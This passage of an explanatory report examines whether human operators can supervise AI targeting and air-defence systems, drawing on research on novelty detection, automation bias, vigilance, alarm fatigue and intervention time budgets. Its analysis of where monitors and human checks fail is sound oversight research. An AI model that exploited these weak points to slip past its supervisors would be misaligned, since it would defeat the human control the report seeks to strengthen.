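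If r is the share of tracks that are unfamiliar, d the share of those that the detector catches, and a the false alarm rate, then the share of alarms that are real is

rd / [rd + (1 − r)a]

As unfamiliar objects become rarer, a smaller share of alarms are real. If only 1 track in 1,000 is unfamiliar, about 9% of alarms are real, even with the 1% false alarm rate.

Cutting the false alarm rate from 20% to 1% while still catching 95% of unfamiliar objects takes a better detector, because adjusting the threshold to reduce false alarms also lets more unfamiliar objects through. The benchmark results are well short of that. A detector that misses 30% of unfamiliar objects at a 5% false alarm rate would flag 7 of the 10 unfamiliar tracks and about 50 familiar ones, so about 1 alarm in 8 would be real. The other three unfamiliar objects would pass with no warning. If most alarms are false, operators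 may start to ignore them.

This arithmetic assumes that the detector scores each track once. A real system may score a track many times as the object approaches. If a single high score raises an alarm, and ten scores each have an independent 1% chance of being a false alarm, then nearly 10% of familiar tracks will trigger at least one. Successive scores for the same object are usually similar, so the true figure would be lower, but testers need to measure false alarms per track as well as per image.

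Unfamiliar inputs also tend to arrive together. After a heavy snowfall, nearly every camera image may be unfamiliar and nearly every alarm correct, but on an ordinary night there may be no unfamiliar objects, so any alarm would be false.

### What a detector cannot learn from familiar data

There is also a mathematical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, proved in 2022 that no method can learn to detect novelty in general without assumptions about what may appear. For a detection rule h, they combine two error rates:

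R_α(h) = (1 − α) R_in(h) + α R_out(h)

R_in is the error rate on familiar inputs, R_out is the error rate on unfamiliar ones, and α is the weight given to the unfamiliar ones, such as their share of all inputs. Detection counts as learnable if some training method, given enough familiar examples, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable error for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar inputs that the assumptions allow. If the assumptions allow every combination, no method can do this except in trivial cases.

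A system can't always detect an unfamiliar situation, because some unfamiliar situations look exactly like familiar ones. For example, a captured cargo drone full of explosives can have the same track as an ordinary delivery. The system should accept that track if such attacks are very rare and flag it if they are frequent. But training data made up only of real deliveries can't show how common attacks are, however many deliveries they include.

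Fang and colleagues also proved that, under fairly mild conditions, detection can be unlearnable even when familiar and unfamiliar cases don't overlap. A finite set of examples is compatible with many boundaries between familiar and unfamiliar. Suppose the training data contain friendly aircraft of various sizes. A slightly larger aircraft might be an ordinary variant missing from the data, or a new enemy type. The training data are the same in both cases, so a training method will produce the same rule, and that rule will be wrong in one of them.

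Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, strengthened the negative result by removing some of its conditions. They also found assumptions under which detection is learnable. One is that every unfamiliar input differs from every familiar one by more than some fixed distance. A detector can then accept anything within that distance of a training example and flag everything else. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms will become rarer as the training examples cover more of the range of familiar inputs.

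The paper suggests that detectors do reasonably well on benchmarks because the images have convenient properties of this kind. Detectors can therefore still be useful despite the theorems, but any guarantee depends on an assumption about what will appear, and someone has to defend that assumption for the place where the system will operate. A minimum gap may be a fair assumption for a weather balloon that drifts over the base, but it is a poor one for an enemy trying to disguise a weapon as a delivery.

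### Novelty and error

A novelty alarm is useful to an operator mainly as a sign that the system may have mislabelled an input. But systems also make mistakes in familiar situations and are often right in unfamiliar ones. Dietterich (2021) lists four threats to a classifier's competence: the input may belong to a new category, resemble few training examples, be ambiguous between two known labels, or resemble examples that people labelled inconsistently. A novelty detector is meant to catch the first two, and even a perfect one could miss the others.

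In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) knew which images were familiar, so they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of a classifier's mistakes it would catch. In most of the 18 tests with new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes, all of them on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images showed known objects under changed conditions, and it also rejected many correct answers.

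When Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs in steps, a classifier's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, 55% and then 38%. A detector that flags every photograph from the first step onwards rejects many correct answers, while one that flags only those from the last step misses many errors.

Guérin and colleagues conclude that researchers should judge a detector by whether it catches errors, not by whether it recognizes novelty. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, uses the same standard. This standard is the right one for comparing detectors before deployment, since Guérin and colleagues found that it changed how the detectors ranked. However, testers can count errors only in the unfamiliar situations they thought to include, so the basic problem remains.

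Rainey and colleagues, who work for the US Navy, the Air Force Research Laboratory and a defence contractor, tested the link between novelty and error on radar images. They trained classifiers on simulated images of ten types of military vehicle, adding heavy random noise so that the classifiers would also work on real images. Their detector used the network's internal features to measure the distance from each new image to the most similar training image, and flagged the new image if that distance exceeded a threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate. The ranges below cover the four classifiers they examined closely.

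| Test images | Flagged as unfamiliar | Correctly classified |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, with noise, as in training | 1–2% | 94–96% |
| Simulated, without noise | 48–92% | 91–99% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 16–32% | 69–87% |
| Real, much steeper viewing angle | 82–96% | 26–81% |
| Photographs of small objects; random noise | 100% | no correct label |

The detector correctly flagged the images without noise as different from the training data, but these flags were nearly useless as warnings of error because the classifiers labeled those images very accurately. On the real images from a similar angle, the classifiers made more mistakes and the detector flagged fewer images. Flagged images in this set were somewhat more likely to be misclassified, but by the paper's counts, the detector failed to flag between 44% and 77% of the misclassified images, depending on the classifier.

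At the steeper angle, the classifier with the most flagged images was also the most accurate. This set had only 114 images of two vehicle types, so its percentages are rough. The experiment also used only one kind of detector, although Rainey and colleagues mention a similar finding with a second. Still, the vehicles and the sensor make the experiment closer to military use than tests on everyday photographs, and the detector flagged every image that had nothing to do with radar.

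### Use in safety engineering and defence

Detection has a clearer role as one of several safeguards. In a 2025 review covering detection for safety assurance, Hodge and colleagues place it within a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe in a stated environment. Before deployment, they would use detection to find gaps in the training data and as one of the tests that software must pass. In operation, a monitor would check whether the safety case's assumptions still hold and record any violations.

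At the air base, for example, the safety case might assume that the training data cover every type of aircraft that flies nearby. The first cargo drone would make that assumption false. Even if nothing went wrong that day, the developers would know from a recorded alarm that they needed to collect new data. False alarms are much less of a problem here than in a live warning, because an analyst can review the records later. The developers also have to decide in advance what the system does after an alarm.

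Engineers then need evidence that the detector itself works, but *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* notes that the field has not established best practice for detecting shifts in complex real-world data such as images. *Toward Maturity-Based Certification of Embodied AI* (Darling, Hesu and colleagues, 2026) proposes certifying AI systems through explicit measurements and scores. Its case study on drone detection measures how uncertain the system's outputs are.

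The US Department of Defense has funded work on this problem at the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. *Knowing When You Don't Know* (Heim, 2022) presents the institute's research on measuring uncertainty in machine-learning models. The institute also leads a centre with the department that studies measurable trust in AI and how people and machines work together, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center to Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems*.

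*Out of Distribution Detection*, an article from the institute, describes a hypothetical failure like Project Maven's in the snow, in which a system trained in the desert mistakes civilian vehicles for military targets. A novelty detector could well detect the snow, but it might then flag every image, and the operator would still not know which vehicles the system had mislabelled.

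## Can an operator notice a failure that the system does not report?

If the novelty detector misses the cargo drone, the console shows only "attack drone, 98%". The operator can still catch the error, but only if they are watching this track and have a reason to doubt the label. That reason could be evidence from outside the system, such as the flight schedule in the logistics office. An operator who knows where the system tends to fail may also doubt its label for any aircraft type that entered service recently. Or the track may not match what the operator expects of an attack, for example if the drone is alone and coming from friendly territory.

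An operator with none of this evidence can judge only by the label, and watching the screen more closely won't help. Even an operator who has the evidence may miss the failure. In several experiments, people followed a machine's wrong advice when the information they needed to reject it was in front of them.

### Experiments with unfamiliar cases

Most studies of people working with AI use data that resemble the AI's training data. *You'd Better Stop!* (Chiang and Yin, 2021) reports a randomised experiment that included data unlike the training data. People relied on the model more for these data than for data like those it was trained on, although models tend to be less accurate on unfamiliar data. Making people aware that the model might do worse on some data reduced this over-reliance, but letting them see how the data were distributed and how well the model performed did not seem to help.

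The pattern varied between tasks in a study by Liu, Lai and Tan (2021). *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations* tested 1,296 people on each of three tasks. In the first, people predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of release before trial. In the second, they predicted whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. In the third, they chose a person's profession from a short online biography. The models were trained only on defendants aged about 25 or over and on longer biographies, so younger defendants and shorter biographies were outside their training data. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from the AI alone and from people without AI.

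| Task | AI, familiar | AI, unfamiliar | People, familiar | People, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating release terms | 68.4 | 55.0 | 60.9 | 55.9 |
| Reoffending | 65.5 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 54.5 |
| Profession | 84.1 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 68.4 |

Guessing would score 50% on the tasks about defendants and 20% on professions. Although the AI's lead over people shrank on unfamiliar cases, people who saw its predictions did not significantly outperform the AI alone on those cases in any task, and on professions they did significantly worse.

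People agreed with the AI's wrong predictions less often for young defendants than for older ones. In the task about release terms, this drop does not show that they sensed the AI was dealing with unfamiliar cases, because the guesses of people who never saw the predictions also matched the AI's mistakes less often for young defendants. In the task about professions, people were no better at rejecting wrong predictions in unfamiliar cases. Liu and colleagues suggest that people may have relied on the AI there because the short biographies gave them too little to judge by.

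These tasks were also harder than recognising the cargo drone would be for someone with the flight schedule. Young defendants were hard for both people and the AI to assess, and no participant had a second source to check.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments, with 3,800 participants in all, in which people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. One apartment was plainly odd, with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and ignored the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it greatly overpriced this apartment. Some participants could see the model's formula, while others saw only its answer. In the first two experiments, those who saw the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price.

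This is surprising, because the formula showed exactly where the price came from. According to the paper, the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. The model could make estimates worse even without the formula. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, participants without a model made better estimates than those with one, although the model improved estimates for ordinary apartments.

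A supervisor also has to tell the unusual case from the ordinary ones around it. *Warnings and Endorsements*, by DosSantos DiSorbo, Ferreira and colleagues, found that people did not vary their corrections to an AI's predictions enough between familiar and unfamiliar cases. People who saw a mix of the two gave answers 143% to 176% further from the best possible prediction than people who saw only one kind. So people could adjust to an AI that was usually reliable or to one that was usually off, but struggled to switch between them. At the air base, nearly every track is familiar, and the operator would have to switch for a single drone.

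### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence, or to miss what the machine does not report. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students did a simulated flying task with gauges they knew were accurate, and some also had a computer aid that announced important events. When the aid failed to announce an event, those students responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had no aid. When the aid wrongly told them to act, they did so about 65% of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

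Both errors matter in air defence. An operator makes an error of commission by accepting the label "attack drone" for the cargo drone, and an error of omission by overlooking a real attacker because the system never marked it. Anyone relying on the camera that missed the Marines under their cardboard box might have made the second error.

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries decided whether an aircraft belonged to their own forces or an enemy's. They then received a suggestion, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little more relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those with the most.

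Horowitz and Kahn argued that the public could stand in for soldiers because they saw no reason why the two groups would differ at identifying aircraft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) casts some doubt on this. The researchers gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds, participants had ten seconds or less but could check the AI's suggestion against a guide to wing and tail shapes. When the suggestion was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

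The paper suggests that military education, including education about AI, may explain the difference. But the cadets were also much better at the task. They identified 77% of aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, while the public identified 52%, barely better than guessing. Although the estimates adjust for practice scores, someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has little basis for rejecting advice. In addition, the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when AI tools were far more common.

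So experiments on the public may overstate how often military staff follow bad advice. But a cadet identifying ten aircraft in a survey works under very different conditions from a crew on a night shift. The suggestions were right or wrong at random, so cadets had no chance to get used to a system that was nearly always right. The test also couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants always gave their own answer before the AI made a suggestion.

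Professional knowledge did not protect people from a misleading AI in a test with 450 nursing students and a dozen licensed nurses. Each reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated how worried they were about the patient, with or without an AI's estimate of the risk of an emergency. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), the researchers' own account, reports that participants distinguished emergencies from other cases 53% to 67% better than without the AI when it was most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when it was most misleading. A fall of 100% would mean that they could no longer tell the two apart, and a larger fall would mean that they worried more about the other cases than about the emergencies.

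The AI struggled with some cases that nurses found easy on their own, and nurses also got these cases wrong after seeing its predictions. A human supervisor should be most useful in such cases. AI Frontiers reports that the nurses did not reliably recognise whether a prediction was right, and that lack of effort did not explain the results. The experiment included few licensed nurses, so it gives little evidence about how much experience helps. It suggests that testing the operator and the system separately can miss failures that appear when they work together.

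### Attention and trust over a long watch

These experiments lasted minutes, and participants answered questions throughout, but an air-defence operator may watch for hours while almost nothing happens. In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth studied this problem for the Royal Air Force, whose radar operators were missing submarines. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank clock face for two hours and were asked to press a key whenever it made one of its occasional double jumps. They missed about 15% of the jumps in the first half hour and more than 25% after that.

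People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1 image in 100 did. A supervisor looking for rare errors in a reliable system is in much the same position.

A reliable system also gives the operator less reason to check it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while an automated system monitored the engine. The volunteers caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it varied. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera likewise found more automation bias with aids that were consistently accurate. A more reliable air-defence system therefore makes fewer errors, but the operator is probably less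 likely to catch each one. The total harm may still fall, but a developer who assumes that the operator will catch the same share of errors as before will overestimate the benefit.

An operator may learn little from daily use about where the system fails, since an air-defence crew rarely learns the true identity of every track. Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, found that people who get little feedback on a model's performance judge it by whether it agrees with them on cases they feel sure about. An operator who sees the system label thousands of airliners correctly may therefore also trust its label for a new type of drone.

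Operators who do little except watch can also lose track of the wider situation. Mica Endsley, a human-factors researcher, defines situation awareness as perceiving what is around, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. An operator may see every symbol on the screen without remembering that a supply flight is due. If the system then makes a mistake, the operator must work out that the flight is due before deciding whether to intervene. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, writes in a Military Times opinion article that operators' skills also decline when their only job is to approve a machine's actions.

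Monitoring can work well when the watch is short. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) describes how US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the controls during a catapult launch because the flight computer handles it more safely. The flight manual tells them to stay out of the loop but monitor the launch closely. The catapult stroke takes only a few seconds, and the pilot can feel the aircraft move as well as read the instruments. An operator watching an air-defence console for hours has neither advantage.

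### When operators stop believing alarms

A novelty detector could draw a tired operator's attention to the right track, but the operator may learn to ignore it if it gives false alarms. In 1995 Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students do a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About nine in ten students roughly matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so those who heard mostly false alarms ignored most of the real ones. If operators did the same when only 1 in 8 of a detector's alarms was real, they would respond to only about an eighth of the real ones.

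Students in a laboratory have less at stake than an air-defence crew, but workers in dangerous jobs also become used to alarms. According to *Military Times*, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine from the 1980s, often stopped with an obscure error message, and operators could press one key to continue. Some did this dozens or hundreds of times a day. When a software fault caused overdoses, one operator restarted the machine several times, giving the patient repeated doses. The machine overdosed six people, three of whom died. *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care* warns of similar alarm fatigue in intensive care, where many of the frequent alerts are false.

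The Therac-25 operators also could not tell from the message what was wrong or how to check. An air-defence operator would be in the same position if an alarm displayed only "unfamiliar". A message such as "no training examples of this aircraft type; check the flight schedule" would at least suggest what to do, but the detector would have to identify which feature of the track was unusual.

### Independent information, and the case of Stanislav Petrov

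Intensive-care staff can often check an alarm by looking at the patient. In *Needs and barriers of healthcare teams to implement real-time AI*, one staff member explains that a heart monitor may report a dangerous rhythm when the patient is only brushing their teeth, which a nurse can see. An air-defence operator usually can't see the aircraft and has to rely on the radar and software that labelled it. A second screen that shows the same data in another format adds little.

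The best-known case of a person rejecting a military computer's warning happened on 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. Shortly after midnight, the system reported that the United States had launched a missile, followed by four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected off high clouds for launches. The system did not use machine learning, but its designers had not allowed for this alignment of sun, cloud and satellite.

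Petrov later gave several reasons for his decision. He had learned to expect that an American first strike would involve a huge number of missiles, so five made little sense. He was an engineer who knew the system well and thought it had gone into service too early. Ground-based radar also showed no missiles. This evidence was independent of the satellites but weak at first, because the radars could not see missiles still below the horizon. His decision therefore depended largely on his expectation about the size of an attack.

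That expectation could easily have misled him. It would have supported the false warning if the reflections had looked like two hundred launches, and it would have led him to dismiss a real attack if the United States had begun with a small strike on Soviet commanders. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been completely sure, and put the odds at about even. He also thought that his colleagues, all professional soldiers trained to follow orders, would have reported an attack if they had been on duty.

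Petrov's case shows that a person can catch a false warning that the machine rates as reliable, but one success doesn't show how often people would do so. He had an advantage over an operator on the loop, because his job was to report warnings and no missile would launch simply because he hesitated.

### Confidence figures, explanations and warnings

Designers often try to help operators by showing how confident the system is. *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge* (Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues, 2023) reports that this can help people combine advice with what they already know. But high confidence can also discourage checking. In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (*Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, 2026) found that people made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. These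 people generally gave its predictions too little weight, so operators can make less effort even if they don't trust the system blindly.

The West Point experiment included a cruder signal of confidence, describing some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. Cadets changed their answers 8.5% of the time after advice from the first group and 4.6% after advice from the second, while the description made almost no difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign that cadets judge advice by the evidence behind it. This is sensible when the testing covered the conditions at hand. But an air-defence system could truthfully be labelled "extensively tested" without having been tested on cargo drones, and cadets would then be more likely to accept its mistake.

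Even accurate confidence figures may not lead to the best decisions. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that showing an AI as more confident than it was could improve the joint performance of people and AI. Overstating confidence can help if people reject too much good advice, but it is risky for a supervisor whose main purpose is to catch bad advice. A developer who chose how to display confidence based on average results in familiar cases could make unfamiliar errors harder to catch.

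In the apartment study and the other experiments, explanations did little to help people catch the AI's errors. Liu and colleagues tested interactive explanations, which let people change details of a case and see how the prediction changed. People given these explanations found the AI's help more useful in the two tasks about defendants, but they agreed with its wrong predictions as often as people given fixed explanations and made no better decisions. In the nursing experiment, notes highlighting the relevant vital signs did not significantly change the effect of the AI's predictions. An explanation that lists "small, low, approaching the base" as reasons for "attack drone" would be accurate, but it might only make the label more convincing.

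Warnings about unusual cases worked better. In their fourth experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues told some participants that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants moved further from the model's inflated price, and seeing the formula no longer made a significant difference. *Warnings and Endorsements* reports that warnings on unfamiliar cases brought people's answers 35% closer to the best prediction on average. Messages confirming that a case was familiar brought them 28% closer, and both together brought them 49% closer.

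In these experiments, the researchers could identify the unusual cases from a few known features, such as the number of bathrooms. A novelty detector at the air base would miss some unfamiliar objects, and labeling those objects familiar could do more harm than displaying nothing. If it missed the cargo drone, the console would label the track familiar as well as hostile. The results therefore support warning operators about unfamiliar objects more than confirming that objects are familiar, unless the detector rarely misses.

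A general warning about AI error does not require a detector. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in a medical setting in which such warnings reduced people's tendency to adopt an AI's biases. This fits Chiang and Yin's result that awareness of a model's weaknesses reduced over-reliance. Neither finding shows how long the effect would last in a crew that hears the same warning before every shift and seldom sees an error.

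Another approach is to have people reach their own judgement before they see the machine's. In their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to price every apartment before showing them the model. After that, seeing the formula no longer made people worse at correcting its large errors, perhaps because they had already noticed the extra bathrooms. An operator could likewise identify a track from the radar data and the flight schedule before the console showed its label. This would take time for every track, and would help only if the operator had received the flight schedule.

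## How much time does a supervisor have to intervene?

An operator who suspects that the "attack drone" is a supply flight has to confirm it and stop the launch before the interceptor leaves. The time budget runs from the first sign of a problem to the last moment an intervention still works. It may be more than a minute for a slow drone approaching an air base, which is enough for a phone call, but only about 20 seconds for a fast missile approaching a ship. The operator of a drone with no radio link has no time to intervene.

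### The steps of an intervention

An operator has to notice the problem, understand what is wrong, decide what to do and send a command, which then has to take effect. The intervention works only if

t_notice + t_understand + t_decide + t_send + t_effect ≤ B

where B is the time budget. Researchers who study how drivers take back control from automated cars make the same comparison. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, call the difference between the budget and the time the driver needs the "takeover buffer". If it is negative, the driver may have to act before understanding the situation.

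On a test range, engineers can measure how long the last two steps take. The time needed to understand the problem is much harder to predict because it depends on where the evidence is and who has it.

The time available also depends on the kind of error. If the system is about to fire at a friendly aircraft, the operator has to stop it before launch, or before impact if the crew can still divert the interceptor. If the system has overlooked an attacker, the operator has to launch an interceptor by hand while it can still reach the target. The operator may learn of the attacker very late, since nothing on the screen draws attention to it.

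### Ninety seconds for the cargo drone

This example uses hypothetical numbers. The base's radar detects the cargo drone at 6 km, and the drone flies at 50 metres per second. To stop a real attacker, the system would have to launch an interceptor before the drone came within 1.5 km. That leaves (6,000 − 1,500) / 50 = 90 seconds.

If the software takes 8 of the 90 seconds to follow the track and label it, the first sign of a problem appears with 82 seconds left. The operator might use that time as follows.

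| Step | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Notice the label "attack drone" | 10 |
| Phone the logistics office, which finds the flight on its schedule | 45 |
| Decide to stop the launch | 5 |
| Send the command | 3 |
| Launcher responds | 1 |

The total is 64 seconds, so the operator succeeds with 18 seconds to spare. If the office takes 20 seconds longer to answer the phone, the operator is too late. Putting the flight schedule on the console might cut the second step to 10 seconds and leave 53 seconds to spare.

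This calculation assumes that the system waits until the last moment to fire. A system with a human on the loop may fire as soon as it has a confident label and the target is in range. If its interceptors reach 4 km, it could launch 40 seconds after detection, only 32 seconds after the label appears. The phone call would then take too long, even though the base had plenty of time to defend itself. A commander can make the system wait longer before firing, but a later launch may leave no time for a second interceptor if the first one misses.

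### Missiles that appear at the horizon

A ship's radar cannot see a low-flying missile until the missile comes over the horizon. The atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, so engineers usually calculate the distance as if the Earth's radius were a third larger than it is. For a radar at height h₁ and a target at height h₂, both in metres, the distance in kilometres is about

d = 4.12 (√h₁ + √h₂)

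In a second hypothetical case, the radar is 20 metres above the sea and the missile flies at 5 metres. The formula gives 4.12 × (4.47 + 2.24), or about 28 km. A missile flying at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, covers that distance in about 92 seconds. At 850 metres per second, it takes about 32 seconds.

The interceptor needs some of this time to reach the missile. Suppose the ship has to hit the missile at least 5 km away, and the interceptor averages 1,000 metres per second. The interceptor must launch 5 seconds before the missile reaches that point, so the ship has about 70 seconds after detection to launch against the slower missile and 22 seconds against the faster one. These are upper limits, because a radar may not pick out a small missile among the waves as soon as it clears the horizon.

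If the software needs 5 seconds to label the faster missile, the operator has about 17 seconds. That's enough time to read a label and press a button, but not to make the 45-second phone call. The operator could still stop the system from firing at a friendly aircraft by mistake, but probably only if they already knew that one was due from that direction.

Raising the radar can add much more time than training the operator to press the button faster. Doubling its height to 40 metres adds about 25 seconds against the slower missile. A radar on an aircraft 3,000 metres above the ship could detect the same missile about 235 km away, or 13 minutes before impact, but the ship would then depend on having an aircraft overhead and a working link to it.

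According to an opinion article on Ukraine in The Cipher Brief, requiring a person to approve every interception during a mass drone attack can cause more casualties than letting a supervised system fire by itself under preset rules. The article's example is Octopus, a Ukrainian interceptor drone designed to destroy Russian drones without such approval. The argument is convincing when almost everything in the air is hostile, but weaker for a base expecting a delivery by air.

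### An hour of searching and a short dive

A loitering weapon circles over an area, searches for a target and dives into it. In a third constructed case, it searches for an hour while an operator watches its video and can call it off. It then selects an ambulance 1 km away and dives at 50 metres per second, reaching it in 20 seconds. If the weapon can't pull out during the last 3 seconds, and the video and commands take a total of 2 seconds to travel, the operator has 15 seconds to recognise the ambulance and call off the attack.

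The hour of searching does not add to those 15 seconds, because the weapon has made no mistake to correct until it selects the ambulance. It does give the operator time to respond to other problems. If they hear that a column of refugees has entered the area, for example, they can recall the weapon at any time before the dive. But attention declines over a long watch, as Mackworth's experiment showed, so the 15 seconds may begin when the operator is least likely to notice.

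### How quickly people respond

Some of the best measurements of how quickly people can take over from a machine come from automated driving. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants, almost all of them in driving simulators. The average time from an alert or hazard until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown, so they had little reason to hurry. Liang and colleagues calculated a shorter average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in data from four car manufacturers.

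These times are closer to a minimum for a weapon's supervisor than to an estimate. Martens and Zhang (2020), in *Transition from automated to manual driving*, point out that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. Most of the experiments also alerted the driver, who could then look at the road to see what was wrong. An air-defence operator gets no alert when the system fails to report an error, and usually can't see the aircraft. The driving times therefore include noticing an alarm and making a first response, but not most of the work of understanding the error.

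The figures also suggest that designers should allow much more than the average reaction time. According to one review cited by Zhang and colleagues, anything under 7 seconds is insufficient for a fully distracted driver; according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Takeover times are skewed, with many fairly quick responses and a long tail of slow ones. Suppose that operators at the air base take a median of 60 seconds to identify the cargo drone and stop the launch, and that their times follow a lognormal curve, a common shape for skewed data, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. The average is then 68 seconds, which is within the 82 seconds available, but about one operator in four would be too late.

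People also adapt to the time they have. In experiments that compared two time budgets, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over when they had the larger one. They may have used the extra time to check their mirrors or adjust their seat. Liang and colleagues report that drivers with tight budgets take over quickly but poorly, that very long budgets bring little further improvement, and that drivers may mistake an early request for a false alarm. So a crew that responds within two seconds in an exercise may have learned to press the button quickly but not to judge whether to press it.

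### Why unfamiliar cases take longer

Practice makes a large difference even in the simple driving task. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over about 1 second faster the second time than the first, which is more than a third of the average takeover time. A crew can rehearse its response to a known fault, but it has had no practice at responding to a new type of failure when one first occurs.

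Drivers also responded 0.58 seconds faster with a request to take over than without one. In a handful of studies, they responded about 1.4 seconds faster when the request used sound or vibration than when it was purely visual, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate it. If a system does not detect its own failure, it issues no request, and the supervisor has none of these aids.

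Identifying an unknown aircraft probably lengthens the delay, because the operator must work out whether the aircraft is new, a sensor is damaged or an enemy is using a decoy, and may have to ask a different person about each. If each call takes 30 seconds, an operator who has to make all three needs 90 seconds, which is more than the time available, unless the first call happens to be the right one. A crew that has seen the same error before would know whom to call.

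An operator might save time by stopping the launch before investigating. This works for the cargo drone if the system can resume in time, but it gives a real attacker more time to approach.

### One person watching several systems

A supervisor who watches several systems has to divide the time among them. In robotics, the number that one person can manage is called the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can work without attention before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the person needs to bring it back to that level. (They prefer the broader term "interaction effort", since much of the work is mental.) The formula is

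fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If the neglect time is 60 seconds and the interaction time is 15 seconds, one person can manage 60/15 + 1 = 5 systems. After attending to one system, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs attention again, which is enough for four others at 15 seconds each. If the neglect time falls to 15 seconds, the operator has time for only one other system, and so can manage only two in total.

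Olsen and Goodrich explain that neglect time shrinks as a task becomes more complex. A simple robot that stops at every obstacle, for example, needs help sooner in a dense forest than in an open field. Unfamiliar conditions could also shorten a weapon's neglect time and lengthen each interaction, since the operator has more to work out. With a neglect time of 15 seconds and an interaction time of 30 seconds, the formula gives 1.5 systems, so in practice the operator can manage only one.

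*Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) found that two common versions of the formula overestimated fan-out, the number of robots a person could manage. The paper's model separates how long a robot can work alone from how long the operator thinks it can. The wider the gap between the two, the further actual fan-out falls below its upper limit.

Such a gap is likely in unfamiliar conditions. Suppose an operator has learned over months that each of five systems needs attention once every 75 seconds. If snow cuts the true neglect time from 60 seconds to 15 and the operator sticks to the old routine, each system will perform unacceptably for 45 of every 75 seconds.

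The formula also assumes that the systems need help one at a time, but snow may affect all five at once. At 15 seconds each, the operator would finish with the fifth after 75 seconds. That is just within the cargo drone's limit of 82 seconds, but with the fast missile's limit of 17 seconds, the operator could deal with only the first system.

Commanding robots in groups can greatly raise the fan-out. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), a paper on a military robot swarm, notes that sending one command to many robots reduces the interaction time for each. If a 15-second command directs ten robots, the interaction time is 1.5 seconds per robot, and with a neglect time of 60 seconds the formula gives a fan-out of 41. But an operator looking for one drone's mistake needs to be able to observe and direct that drone individually, and Perkins (2025), in *A Predictive Model for Understanding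 and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams*, found that commanding groups reduces this ability.

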